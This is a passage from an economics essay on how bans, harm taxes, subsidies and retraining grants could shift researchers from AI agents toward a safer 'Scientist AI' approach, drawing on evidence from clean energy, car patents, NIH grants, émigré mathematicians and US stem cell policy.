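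A threat to ban A is more credible when the harm is severe. When δ exceeds 2Δ, even the improved A does more harm than good, so a regulator who cares about welfare has no reason to legalise it. The threat is least credible when harm is moderate and grows with quality. Suppose A's harm is always 60 percent of its benefit. Society might gain from a threat to ban A, since this would send researchers to B. But if B then fails to advance, enforcing the ban means giving up a technology that does more good than harm. Researchers can foresee that the regulator will relent, so many will stay on A. Gans leaves this case to future work, and notes that a regulator's unwillingness to withdraw a technology makes its adoption irreversible in practice.

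The policy of Guerreiro and colleagues doesn't require such a promise. Their regulator makes a new decision after the trial, and by then it would want to approve a good system or withdraw a bad one anyway. A regulator who prefers a ban could get part of the same advantage by announcing from the start that any improved version of A will be legal but subject to the full harm tax. Researchers would then face the same rewards as under an ordinary harm tax.

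## Paying researchers to work on the safer approach

Bans, taxes and liability lower what researchers can earn from a harmful approach, while a subsidy raises what they can earn from the alternative. Economists have worked out the effects of research subsidies most fully for energy, where cleaner sources lag behind fossil fuels.

### How a temporary subsidy can redirect research for good

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues built the standard model in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). An economy uses clean and dirty inputs, and in each period every scientist chooses which of the two to improve. A success raises the quality of one machine by a fixed percentage, and the scientist profits from the better machine for one period. No two scientists work on the same machine, so they don't crowd each other out as they do in Gans's model.

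Three forces shape the choice. The lagging technology produces less, so its output sells at a higher price, which favours working on it. The leading technology has the larger market. Success also builds on existing quality, so a 10 percent improvement to a good machine is worth more than a 10 percent improvement to a poor one. If both kinds of research are equally difficult, the three forces combine into

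reward for clean / reward for dirty = (A_c/A_d)^n × [(1 + g·s_c)/(1 + g·s_d)]^(n − 1), where n = (1 − α)(ε − 1).

A_c and A_d are the qualities of the two technologies, s_c and s_d are the shares of scientists working on them, and g is how much a technology's quality grows in a period when all scientists work on it. The share of income spent on machines is α. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily users can replace one input with the other. If dirty energy becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to clean energy, its use relative to clean energy falls by ε percent. Scientists favour the more advanced technology when ε is above 1, where n is positive, and the less advanced one when ε is below 1, where the inputs complement each other.

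If ε is above 1 and dirty technology starts far enough ahead, every scientist works on it, which widens its lead and gives the next scientist even more reason to choose it. A large enough subsidy for clean research reverses this. Once clean technology is slightly ahead, scientists choose it without the subsidy, so the government can end the payments.

The table applies the model's formulas to a case where clean technology starts at half the quality of dirty technology. It uses values close to the paper's, with α at one third and quality growing by 10 percent every five years.

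| | ε = 3, start now | ε = 3, start in 10 years | ε = 10, start now | ε = 10, start in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor by which the subsidy must multiply clean profits | 2.6 | 3.4 | 103 | 323 |
| Years the subsidy must last | 40 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| Years of clean research needed to match the growth from five years of dirty research | 15 | 15 | 35 | 45 |

Delay is harmful because dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime. The harm is greater when substitution is easy, since users then rely almost entirely on the better technology and gain little from the other until it catches up. In the simulations of Acemoglu and colleagues, waiting ten years does as much harm as cutting consumption by 8.5 percent in every period, if the elasticity of substitution (ε) is 10 and people discount the future by 0.1 percent a year. Their simulated subsidy is nevertheless smaller at ε = 10 than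 at ε = 3, because they infer the starting gap between the two technologies from how much fossil fuel the world uses, and a smaller gap can explain that use when substitution is easy.

AI improves much faster than energy technology. If a year of research doubled an approach's quality, a subsidy could close the same gap in two years. But each year of delay would multiply the subsidy needed by 2.5 at ε = 3 and by 64 at ε = 10. These figures assume that progress on one approach doesn't help the other. Agents and Scientist AI would probably share chips and many training methods, so the real gap may be smaller and easier to close.

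Acemoglu and colleagues also compare their model with a version in which scientists are randomly split between the two technologies and policy cannot move them. In that version, environmental disaster comes later without regulation, because fewer scientists improve dirty technology. But a temporary subsidy cannot prevent it, and the government has to keep raising its carbon tax forever. As in the worked example based on Gans, the right policy depends on whether researchers can move.

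### Replacing agents or guarding them

A temporary subsidy prevents disaster only if clean technology can replace dirty technology well enough. In the model, the elasticity of substitution between the two, ε, must be at least 1/(1 − α), or 1.5 when α is one third. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, the use of dirty inputs will keep growing even if all research moves to clean technology, because demand for both clean and dirty inputs rises as the economy gets richer. The government then has to regulate permanently.

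Another version of the model may fit AI better. In it, research either makes machines more productive or reduces the pollution from machines already in use. Subsidies can still prevent disaster, but because reducing pollution doesn't replace the polluting machines, the subsidies have to be permanent, and they slow long-run growth by taking scientists away from work on productivity.

LawZero proposes to use Scientist AI both as a research tool for scientists and as a guardrail for agents. As a research tool, it would be a substitute for agents and might need public money only until it caught up with them. As a guardrail, it would make agents safer and so more attractive to use. Developers would keep improving agents, and the guardrail would need new work as agents became more capable. A government that expects to fund this work for only a few years should therefore know which use it is funding.

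Hémous, one of the model's four creators, warns in the lecture *Green Innovation and Climate Policies* (2024) that intermediate technologies can also backfire. Natural gas pollutes less than coal, so the American shale gas boom reduced emissions at first. But in a later model by Hémous and three co-authors, the boom also made fossil-fuel research more profitable and drew innovation away from green energy. Agents with guardrails might similarly draw research away from systems that are not agents.

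### Why a subsidy works better with a tax

The optimal policy in the clean–dirty model includes both a carbon tax, which deals with today's pollution, and a research subsidy. The subsidy is needed because much of the value of a better solar panel comes from the still better panels that other people will build from it, and its inventor earns nothing from those, whereas an improvement to gas power earns most of its value now. As Hémous points out, clean research would therefore be underpaid even if the carbon tax were exactly right and patents never expired.

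A high enough carbon tax could redirect research by itself, but it would reduce current production more than a tax combined with a research subsidy. In one simulation, with ε at 10, the initial tax has to be 40 times as high without the subsidy as with it. The ratio is so large partly because the tax with the subsidy is very low.

A subsidy without a tax can even reduce welfare. In the worked example with Δ = 1, δ = 1.5 and a 10 percent chance that B is harmful, the social optimum has about 94 percent of researchers on B, compared with 12 percent without regulation. A subsidy could attract the rest by making B's researchers earn about seven times as much. But welfare would fall from 0.295 to 0.20, because B would usually advance alone and half the firms would keep using the old, harmful version of A. The highest welfare a subsidy can achieve by itself is 0.299, by moving about 12 percent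 of researchers to B. A harm tax on A alone gives 0.435.

This example understates what subsidies could achieve because it ends after one more round of research. Over a longer period, B could improve until firms gave up A voluntarily, as happens with strong substitutes in the clean–dirty model. The harm A did in the meantime would still count against the policy.

Subsidies have an advantage for countries that act alone. If some countries tax carbon and others don't, polluting industries move to the untaxed countries and enlarge the market for dirty research there. Hémous found in earlier work that this can raise global emissions. He recommends that countries acting alone develop clean technology themselves and combine the subsidy with a tax on trade. Canada and Germany can pay for an alternative that people in the United States or China might adopt, even though they can't tax or ban agents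 there.

### What fuel prices did to car patents

The main test of the theory comes from the car industry. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues collected car patents from 80 countries. They counted patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, and those on internal combustion engines as dirty.

Carmakers sell in different countries, so a rise in fuel tax in one country affects some firms more than others. For each firm, the economists averaged fuel prices across 25 countries, giving more weight to large economies and to countries where the firm had patented before the study period. They related the firm's patents between 1978 and 2005 to the fuel price it had faced two years earlier, its stock of past patents, and the patents of other inventors in the countries where its researchers worked. The method accounts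 for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected every firm in a given year.

Firms that faced higher fuel prices produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. Hémous, who worked on the study, reports that when fuel prices rose by 10 percent, dirty patents that improved petrol engines without saving fuel fell by about 8 percent. Dirty patents that make engines more efficient, called "grey" patents, rose by less than 3 percent, an increase not statistically distinguishable from zero.

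Past research also mattered, as the model predicts. Firms with more patents of one type, clean or dirty, went on to produce more of that type. Patents by other inventors nearby had a similar effect.

This is good evidence that prices redirect innovation and that a technology's lead sustains itself. It is weaker evidence that subsidies redirect innovation, because a higher fuel price acts like a carbon tax, not a research grant. Patents also don't show whether firms redirected their existing engineers or hired new ones.

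Newer work raises doubts about whether clean research replaces dirty research. Rozendaal, an economist at Tilburg University, and a co-author studied car patents from 2000 to 2016. They found that environmental standards reliably increased clean patents, mainly for electric and hydrogen vehicles. Fuel taxes seemed to increase them too, but fuel prices net of tax did not. They found no evidence that any of these policies reduced dirty patenting. If that result is right, the extra clean research came from outside the pool of engine researchers, or from firms that expanded. The car industry's pool of researchers was then not fixed in those years, and a subsidy for Scientist AI might likewise add researchers to that approach without taking any away from agents.

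Hémous reports that the European Union's emissions trading system also increased green innovation, by 10 percent. The system covers only plants above a certain size, so economists could estimate its effect by comparing regulated firms with similar unregulated ones.

A policy that rewards AI developers for work on a safer approach could reduce their efforts to make agents safer, especially if work on one could count towards an obligation on the other. There is some evidence of a similar effect in China, where carmakers must earn credits both for fuel economy and for producing electric and other new-energy vehicles. *Directed Technical Change Under Regulation* (Dustmann and Zhang, 2025) found that this policy made electric cars cheaper relative to petrol cars, but that petrol cars' fuel economy then improved more slowly, because building electric cars was another way to comply.

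### Choosing what to subsidise

Classifying car patents as clean or dirty took judgement, even though it was well known that a car running on wind power would pollute less than one burning petrol. Hybrids count as clean although they burn petrol, and efficient engines needed their own category. AI approaches are much harder to separate. For example, a method for estimating the probability that an action causes harm could be used in a Scientist AI or to make an agent better at planning.

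Companies also have reason to describe their work as whatever the government pays for. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, notes that each year American tax authorities rejected 20 to 30 percent of the spending that firms claimed under the research tax credit. The tax authorities only had to decide whether the work was research, while an AI agency would also have to decide whether it was research on the safer approach.

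The agency might also subsidize the wrong approach. Suppose the chance that B is harmful is 40 percent instead of 10, and the government already taxes A's harm but can't tax B's. As the worked example showed, the tax then leaves only 3 percent of researchers on A, when about 80 percent would be best for society. Subsidizing B would lower welfare further, but a subsidy that made A's researchers earn four times as much would raise it from 0.218 to 0.26. The government would then be taxing A for its proven harm while paying people to improve it, which would be right only if its estimate of B's risk was correct.

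A government that offers prizes still has to choose which problems to favor. Bryan and Lemus showed that an efficient policy has to depend on inventions that people could have made but didn't. In the earlier example with two researchers and problems worth 160 and 100, both choose the larger problem because it offers each of them 60, compared with 50 for the smaller one. Doubling both prizes raises those amounts to 120 and 100, so both researchers still choose the larger problem. To get one of them to switch, the government has to raise the smaller prize alone, from 100 to more than 120.

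That figure depends on the problem the researcher gave up. If the larger problem were worth 180, the smaller prize would have to exceed 135. If it were worth more than 200, both researchers should work on it and the smaller problem should get no bonus. To set the right prize for an advance in Scientist AI, an agency therefore needs to assess both the advance and what the same people would have achieved working on agents, net of harm.

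This objection applies to every policy that affects the direction of research, including doing nothing, and a subsidy can be useful without being perfect. In the clean–dirty model, a rough subsidy is enough if it is large and favors the right approach. The danger is greatest when nobody knows which approach is right.

### Whether the money buys research or raises pay

Spending on researchers is their number multiplied by their pay. Romer uses this to show that if the number of scientists is fixed, a general research subsidy only raises their pay. Goolsbee found signs of this in American wage data in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). During the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending grew by 11 percent relative to the economy. Romer reports Goolsbee's estimates that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers'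 by 5 percent. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Firms without government money also had to pay the higher wages, so they did less research.

That last effect is partly the aim of a policy meant to steer research. If a subsidy for Scientist AI makes it more expensive to hire people to build agents, fewer people will build them. Romer accepts that targeted grants can move scientists from one firm to another even when the total number is fixed. But he says this benefits society only if the government allocates researchers better than the market does, and that even strong supporters of the American programmes hesitated to claim this. The claim is easier to defend when the market ignores a known external harm, though it still requires a reasonable estimate of the harm from the alternative.

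How much research a subsidy adds depends on how many more people work in a field when the rewards rise. *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) estimates this response from American patent applications and stock prices from 1970 to 2019. When the expected payoff in a field rose by 1 percent, the number of inventors working in it rose by 0.14 percent within a year. This one-year response was 0.17 percent before 1996 and 0.07 percent afterwards. The ten-year response was between 0.12 and 0.3 percent. If a subsidy raised everyone's payoff equally, a response of 0.14 percent would mean that about 12 percent of the extra money paid for additional researchers and the rest went into higher rewards.

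A small field has an advantage because little of the subsidy goes to researchers who would have worked in it anyway. The estimates also come from ordinary changes in established fields, so they may not apply to a field that began with about a dozen researchers.

Established firms may also respond by offering researchers more money. In the model of Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, they hire more researchers than they need and pay them more, so that potential rivals can't afford to innovate. In industries where established firms spent more on research, fewer new firms appeared, and the relationship was stronger where researchers were slow to move. This is only a correlation, but it suggests a leading AI company could cancel out part of a subsidy for a rival approach. Here too, the economists would combine a subsidy for new entrants with a tax on established firms.

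Romer would rather pay to train more scientists. This avoids driving up scientists' pay, but it takes years, and the newly trained scientists may join the leading approach anyway. In his data, foreign students responded faster than American ones. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded each year rose from 4,500 to 9,000 for foreigners and from about 8,000 to 10,000 for citizens. A country that wants researchers on a safer approach quickly may therefore do better by offering both fellowships and visas than by offering either alone.

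The Canadian and German commitment to LawZero, which Bengio put at more than $200 million in October 2026, will test some of this. Romer assumed around 2000 that hiring and equipping a researcher cost $200,000 a year, and at that price the money would pay for 1,000 researcher-years. If LawZero had to spend $2 million a year on each researcher to compete with the leading companies, the money would pay for 100 researcher-years. It is too early to know how many people the commitment will attract, or whether they will come from work on agents.

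## How readily scientists change direction

An approach such as Scientist AI can gain researchers when people who build agents learn to build it, when people who already know how to build it leave other employers, and when students choose it as their first field. The most detailed evidence is about established scientists who have to learn something new, and it comes mostly from medicine and mathematics.

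### What it costs to redirect a biomedical scientist

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, usually lets scientists propose their own projects. It also issues targeted calls, each with roughly $2–3 million set aside for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours. In *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Kyle Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies.

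To measure how far each scientist would have to move, he first used an algorithm from the medical database PubMed to compare the text of each call with the scientist's earlier publications. The algorithm scores two documents as similar when both often use the same rare terms.

Myers then looked at who applied, using data on about 140,000 scientists and more than 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call. Scientists applied in about one pairing in 1,800. In his model, a scientist applies when the expected gain from the grant outweighs the drawbacks of moving to its topic. Larger budgets and closer topics both attract applicants, so comparing the two effects shows how much money makes up for a given distance between a scientist's work and the grant's topic.

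Competition complicates the comparison because a scientist who sees a large budget expects many rivals. This makes applying less attractive and can make scientists look less interested in money than they are. In the article's appendix, Myers first predicts each scientist's chance of applying from the budget and the similarity score, then adds up these predictions to find how many rivals each scientist should expect. He then estimates the effect of money again with the number of rivals held constant, which raises the estimate by about 70 percent in one version of the model.

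Topic similarity still affects whether scientists apply far more than budget does. In that version, a budget one standard deviation larger raises the chance of applying by about 4 in 10,000, while a topic one standard deviation closer raises it by 17 or 18 in 10,000. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 percent for similarity has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A funding call therefore mainly attracts the few scientists whose work is already close to its topic.

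Myers has expressed the cost of changing direction in several ways. According to the abstract of his working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a change of one standard deviation requires a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The appendix to the published article also gives the fourfold figure. In a 2019 summary on a London School of Economics blog, Myers wrote that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million for a 30 percent change, much more than NIH awards under any of its common grants. His lecture slides in *The Economics of Science* (2024) put the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10 percent more expected funding produces a 1 percent change in direction.

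These figures are roughly consistent. With an elasticity of 0.1, a 30 percent change takes 300 percent more money, or four times as much, and an extra $1 million a year over a four-year grant comes to $4 million. The published abstract is more cautious than the working paper's, giving no sum and saying only that a small change takes "a substantial amount of funding in expectation".

A standard deviation is not a large change. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Her next project might be a dengue vaccine in monkeys, a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, or a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. These three projects span two standard deviations, yet all are within virology.

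Changing direction is expensive partly because a single piece of equipment often costs more than $100,000. Specialised knowledge and attachment to a topic also hold scientists back. The estimate may be too high, however. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fund topics where the agency has no active grants, and if scientists avoid those topics for other reasons, the estimate will include some of that dislike as well as the cost of changing direction.

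The $4 million pays for research as well as switching. Myers found that targeted grants produced at least as many publications as ordinary ones. More productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, and he thinks this may more than offset the extra cost.

To find out whether the grants changed what people studied, he compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. His accounts of how long this lasted differ. In the 2019 summary he says that the effects faded after four to five years, but in the 2024 slides he answers "yes" to whether redirections persist. In the appendix he follows winners for only five years, so those results can't show what happens later.

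Money without a prescribed topic seems to redirect scientists very little. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at major American research universities how a hypothetical grant of randomly varied size and length would change their work. Realistic changes to the grant, of around 15 to 30 percent, altered the probability of choosing a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. Larger grants inclined professors towards expanding their existing work, and smaller ones towards exploring. A government that simply gave AI laboratories more money might therefore get more of the same research.

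### Why a ban may move people when a bonus does not

Myers's results apply to established researchers. In the sample he used to study the effects of grants, the average applicant had won a first major NIH grant about eight years earlier and had published 17 papers as first or last author. Only about a fifth of applicants to targeted calls counted as new investigators. His method also needs earlier publications to measure how far someone would have to move, so it can't estimate the cost of moving for a student who hasn't yet published.

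He also studied a bonus for changing topic. Scientists could decline it and carry on as before, but a ban would take away that option. Suppose work on agents is worth 100 to a researcher, work on Scientist AI is worth 80, and switching would cost her 50. She will switch for a subsidy only if it exceeds 70. If a ban makes her work on agents worthless, she gains 30 by switching even without a subsidy. If switching would instead cost her 90, she won't switch even under the ban, and will look for a job outside both approaches.

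The large sums Myers reports are therefore a better guide to the effects of subsidies than to those of bans. A harm tax is an intermediate case because it reduces, but may not eliminate, the value of work on agents.

### Mathematicians who left crowded fields

Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, studied what happened when existing work became less rewarding. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and about a third settled in the United States. They made up about 1 percent of mathematicians there, but their earlier output equalled 3.4 percent of what American mathematicians had published. They also specialised in different fields. Partial and ordinary differential equations, for example, accounted for 18 percent of Soviet papers and 5 percent of American ones.

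Borjas and Doran used the American Mathematical Society's publication records to label the ten most popular Soviet fields "Soviet-style" and the other 63 "American-style". They followed Americans who had first published before 1992 and could not have known that the émigrés were coming, and compared those who had started in Soviet-style fields with those who had started in American-style ones.

Before the Soviet Union collapsed, mathematicians who had started in Soviet-style fields wrote 30 to 35 percent of their later papers in other fields. By 2005 this share had risen to about 50 percent. Mathematicians who had started in American-style fields wrote about 20 percent of their papers in Soviet-style fields, and that share hardly changed. With controls for experience and lasting differences between individuals, the arrival of the émigrés was associated with a 12-percentage-point rise in the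 rate at which the first group worked outside the fields they started in, relative to the second group.

Immigration probably didn't cause the whole rise, since mathematicians in other countries also moved away from Soviet-style fields. Borjas and Doran roughly estimate that the influx into the United States accounts for 7.5 points, which is still a large response to a 3.4 percent increase in competition. Mathematicians have no laboratories to re-equip, so they could probably change fields more easily than the scientists Myers studied.

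Scientists still took time to change fields. The number of people publishing for the first time outside their original group of fields began to rise sharply only about five years after the émigrés arrived. Before 1992, someone who had started in a Soviet-style field published their first American-style paper 2.3 years after their previous paper. After 1992, this gap was 5.1 years. Consecutive papers within Soviet-style fields were about 0.8 years apart in both periods.

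After controlling for other factors, entering a new group of fields added about 0.8 years to the usual gap between a mathematician's papers before 1992 and 2.1 years afterwards. If the estimates of the usual gap and the added time are both right, a mathematician changing fields published at half the normal rate in the earlier period and about a quarter of it in the later one. Part of the delay may have led to the move rather than resulted from it, because people who were struggling to publish had more reason to try something else.

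AI researchers who move after a ban might be similarly unproductive at first. In the worked example, the ban beats doing nothing only if each mover is at least 41 percent as productive as an experienced researcher. The rate for the later transitions is below that level, so the ban might not beat doing nothing until the movers have finished retraining. However, papers are an imperfect measure of progress, and AI researchers may retrain faster than mathematicians.

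Tenure reduced the effect of the influx on first-time moves by 3.5 percentage points, and the influx caused little or no movement among roughly the most prolific 1 percent of mathematicians. Borjas and Doran think the best researchers gained from working near talented newcomers, because they could switch more quickly than others when they chose to. If AI is similar, the number of researchers who leave the leading approach will overstate how much ability it has lost.

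New mathematicians also responded. The share of first-time American authors publishing in a Soviet-style field fell from 33 percent in 1989 to 22 percent in 2007. Relative to newcomers in other countries, the share fell by 5.5 percentage points.

Together, these choices changed American mathematics only modestly. The Soviet-style share of American papers fell from 33.4 percent before 1992 to 29.8 percent between 1992 and 2009. Among established mathematicians, it fell only to 31.6 percent. Newcomers' choices therefore explain about half of the overall fall, although newcomers wrote only 40 percent of the later papers.

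### A $150 sensor that redirected computer scientists

Researchers may also move because someone else has made a new field easier to enter. *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) examines the Kinect, a motion sensor that Microsoft launched for its Xbox console in November 2010. It cost $150, while the 3D cameras researchers had been using cost $10,000 to $20,000. It also did much of the image processing that researchers had previously written their own software to do. Within a week of the launch, a Spanish student had published free code that connected it to ordinary computers.

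Furman and Teodoridis analysed computer science and electrical engineering papers published from four years before the launch to four years after. They compared motion-sensing researchers with others who had a similar earlier output, number of co-authors and range of topics. They used software to sort the papers into topics by their wording, then measured how varied each researcher's topics were and how far they shifted from year to year.

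After the launch, the people working on motion sensing published more, on more varied topics and further from their earlier work. The effects were stronger for those new to motion sensing. One researcher who had worked on sound waves, for example, began combining audio and video to detect seizures in infants.

The result for these outsiders is weaker than it sounds because Furman and Teodoridis selected only people who began publishing on motion sensing after the launch, and who had therefore already changed direction. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the sensor's low price from that of the work it saved, although Furman and Teodoridis believe the saved work mattered more.

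Even so, the case is closer to AI than vaccine research is, and nobody had to pay these researchers to change topic. A government that wanted people to try Scientist AI could fund free software, data and trained models for it. This would make it easier for anyone to start, including students and people a grant committee would not have thought to approach.

### Pay that scientists give up for freedom

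Scientists don't always choose the work that pays best. In *Do Scientists Pay to be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same person and found that those with more freedom to take part in science paid less. Comparing different people could hide this tradeoff, because the most able may get both higher pay and more freedom.

Myers sets out the model behind the comparison. If γ is a scientist's ability, measured by what she would earn in an ordinary job, a job with scientific freedom pays

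γ × (1 + φβ − α).

Here α is the value a scientist places on freedom, β is what her science is worth to the employer, and φ is the share of that value she receives. If α is 0.3 and φβ is 0.1, a scientist who could earn $100,000 in an ordinary job would earn $80,000 in the freer one. She would take the freer job because the freedom is worth $30,000 to her, which is more than the $20,000 she gives up in salary.

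LawZero could benefit from a similar preference if some researchers care enough about safety to accept less than a leading company would pay. But preferences can also keep people where they are. A researcher who enjoys building agents will want extra pay to stop, and Myers's estimate includes this cost.

### What would differ in AI

If a change of direction of the size Myers examined costs $4 million, the $200 million that Canada and Germany have committed to LawZero would pay for about 50. The true number could be much higher or lower, because AI researchers work under very different conditions from the scientists in that study.

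AI researchers should be able to change technical direction more easily than biologists in some respects. Much of their work is software, which people can copy, and methods for training one kind of model often help with another. Most of those at companies also have no tenure to protect. If the workforce is young, fewer people have spent decades on one method, and the results for mathematicians suggest that a young workforce will change direction more readily.

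Company researchers also don't choose their projects as freely as professors do. Several of the 21 biomedical researchers Coburn interviewed for *Why researchers change direction* mentioned that institutions had reassigned malaria researchers to Covid. An AI company could do the same if a rule made its main product unprofitable, and a few executives might move hundreds of people with one decision. The company could also keep them on that product in the hope that the rule wouldn't last.

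Access to computing power is probably the largest obstacle for researchers who want to leave a leading AI company. A biologist who changes topic may need a new instrument, but a researcher who leaves such a company may lose access to computers that no individual could buy. Scientist AI might also need a great deal of computing power before anyone could tell whether it works as well as agents do. Researchers may therefore move only if enough money and colleagues move too, so a policy could have little effect until it is large enough to move a whole group.

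Company shares can tie people to their jobs as well. Employees often receive shares over several years and lose those they haven't yet earned if they leave. Someone due to receive another $3 million in shares would give that up by joining a nonprofit, however easily she could learn the new approach. She would keep the shares if she changed approach within the company. The cost of moving to Scientist AI may therefore depend more on who employs the people working on it than on how different it is from agents.

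Regulation would change some of these costs. If an adoption ban on agents made a company's shares fall, employees would have less to lose by leaving. The ban might also leave computers idle, making them cheaper for people working on other approaches. Estimates of switching costs made before a ban could therefore be too high once it takes effect. A subsidy for Scientist AI would leave the value of the shares largely intact, so it would have to compensate people for giving them up.

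California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. In places that do enforce them, a researcher might have to wait before starting a job at a competitor, but could still change approach while working for the same employer.

When research is concentrated on a few methods, people can move easily between projects that use them. But if nearly everyone trains agents, few people have experience close to a very different approach, and Myers's results suggest that those few will provide most of the early response. Scientist AI would attract more people if most of what agent builders know carried over to it, but much of their skill in training systems to pursue goals may not.

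### How long each kind of movement takes

A researcher who already has the right skills can move to a new employer within months, but the number of such researchers is limited. These moves may also add little to the approach as a whole. If LawZero hires a professor who already works on systems that estimate probabilities, she may get more done there, but the number of people working on such systems stays the same.

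Retraining can bring in many more people, but the mathematicians' experience suggests that they could take years to become fully productive. The effect of newcomers' choices also builds slowly, because most researchers in any given year are already in the field, but it doesn't depend on anyone abandoning an existing skill.

The table shows how long newcomers alone would take to raise B's share of the pool from 12 to 48 percent, the level at which the ban in the worked example beats doing nothing. It assumes that nobody changes approach, the pool stays the same size, and people leave both approaches at the same rate.

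| Share of the pool replaced each year | All newcomers choose B | Three quarters choose B | Half choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 years | 17 years | 57 years |
| 10% | 5 years | 8 years | 28 years |
| 20% | 2 years | 4 years | 13 years |

Newcomers could therefore change the allocation within a few years if turnover is high and nearly all newcomers prefer B. If only half choose B, the change takes more than a decade even at the highest rate in the table. A fast-growing field would shift sooner than one with the same number of departures and no growth, because newcomers would make up more of it. AI techniques also change quickly, so researchers might replace both approaches before a slow shift was complete.

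A regulator could try to speed up retraining by paying for it. Myers notes that scientific funders spend almost nothing on helping scientists change what they study, because funders nearly always expect new results in return for a grant. A grant for retraining could cover a researcher's pay and computing costs for a year or two without requiring publications. Mathematicians who changed fields had a gap in their output, which researchers without tenure may be unable to risk.

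## What happened when the United States restricted stem cell research

A funder can also discourage scientists from working on a topic by refusing to pay for it. The US government did this with human embryonic stem cell research from 2001 to 2009. Scientists elsewhere faced different rules, so economists can compare their work with that of American scientists over the same years.

### The August 2001 policy

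Embryonic stem cells can turn into any of the body's more than 200 cell types, while adult stem cells, such as those in bone marrow, can form far fewer. Scientists at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, using a process that destroys the embryo. The cells keep dividing in the laboratory, and the descendants of one embryo's cells form a "line" that many scientists can share.

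Since 1996, Congress had barred federal money for research that destroys embryos, so the biotechnology company Geron paid for the Wisconsin work. The Clinton administration then decided that NIH could fund research on stem cell lines that others had derived with private money, and NIH invited applications in August 2000. Officials postponed the first review meeting in April 2001, after George W. Bush had become president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*. On 9 August, Bush announced that federal money could go only to research on lines that already existed.

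NIH listed 78 such lines, but only 21 were usable. Companies, donors and state governments could still pay for work on new lines. However, a scientist with a federal grant had to keep that work physically separate, which often meant building a second laboratory.

The policy was much weaker than the research prohibition in Gans's model. It gave American scientists less than they had expected a year earlier, but it wasn't a cut, because the federal government had not funded research on these cells before.

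### How far American research fell behind

In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) started with 16 papers on human embryonic stem cells that an NIH report had named as seminal just before the policy. They counted how many papers from the United States and from other countries cited these 16 each year up to 2007.

The American share of research was shrinking in many fields, so a fall in its share of stem cell research would prove little by itself. The study therefore also measured follow-on research for 51 seminal papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists pioneered both fields in 1998, but no policy restricted RNA interference. The estimated shortfall is the amount by which American follow-on research on stem cells fell behind foreign research, after allowing for the trend in RNA interference.

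| Period | Estimated US shortfall | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% | 24% to 69% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% | 46% to 68% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% | 12% to 43% |
| 2007 alone | 21% | 48% shortfall to 20% surplus |

(The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.)

The improvement after 2003 is well supported, since the intervals for the two periods don't overlap. A full recovery is less certain. Furman and colleagues report that by 2007 American output was statistically indistinguishable from foreign output, but the estimate for that year is so imprecise that the shortfall could still have been nearly 50 percent. In their abstract, they put the overall shortfall at 35 to 40 percent.

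The August 2001 announcement came too late to explain most of that year's fall. Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, and they attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election. Even the election came too late to affect many papers from the first half of 2001. They also estimate a 36 percent shortfall for 1999, well before either event, although that estimate is only weakly significant. Estimates for single years are therefore noisy, and it is hard to separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the uncertainty before it.

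### Why other counts find no decline

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted papers on human embryonic stem cells instead of citations to early work. Americans contributed 34 percent of these papers between 1999 and 2010, compared with 29 percent of papers on other stem cells and 34 percent of those on RNA interference over about the same years. Vakili and colleagues conclude that, after a brief lag, the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (2012) also found no decline in the American contribution.

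These results conflict less than they seem to. Scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the first five years after the Wisconsin discovery, so even a large American shortfall in 2002 and 2003 would barely change a total for 1999 to 2010. The two methods also count different people, because a paper can cite the Wisconsin discovery without using the cells. The specialists may have carried on while Americans in neighbouring fields, who might otherwise have taken up the cells, did less with them than their foreign colleagues.

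Countries with stricter rules did much worse. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan, where laws or cultural norms constrained embryonic stem cell research. Most of them banned it by law. Together the ten produced 28 percent of papers on other stem cells but only 11 percent of those on human embryonic stem cells. Classifying countries took some judgement, and other researchers have counted Japan as permissive, but the gap remains without Japan, at 19 and 7 percent. Legal restrictions seem to have reduced research far more than the American limits on funding did, although this comparison doesn't control for other differences between countries.

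### Who paid for the work to continue

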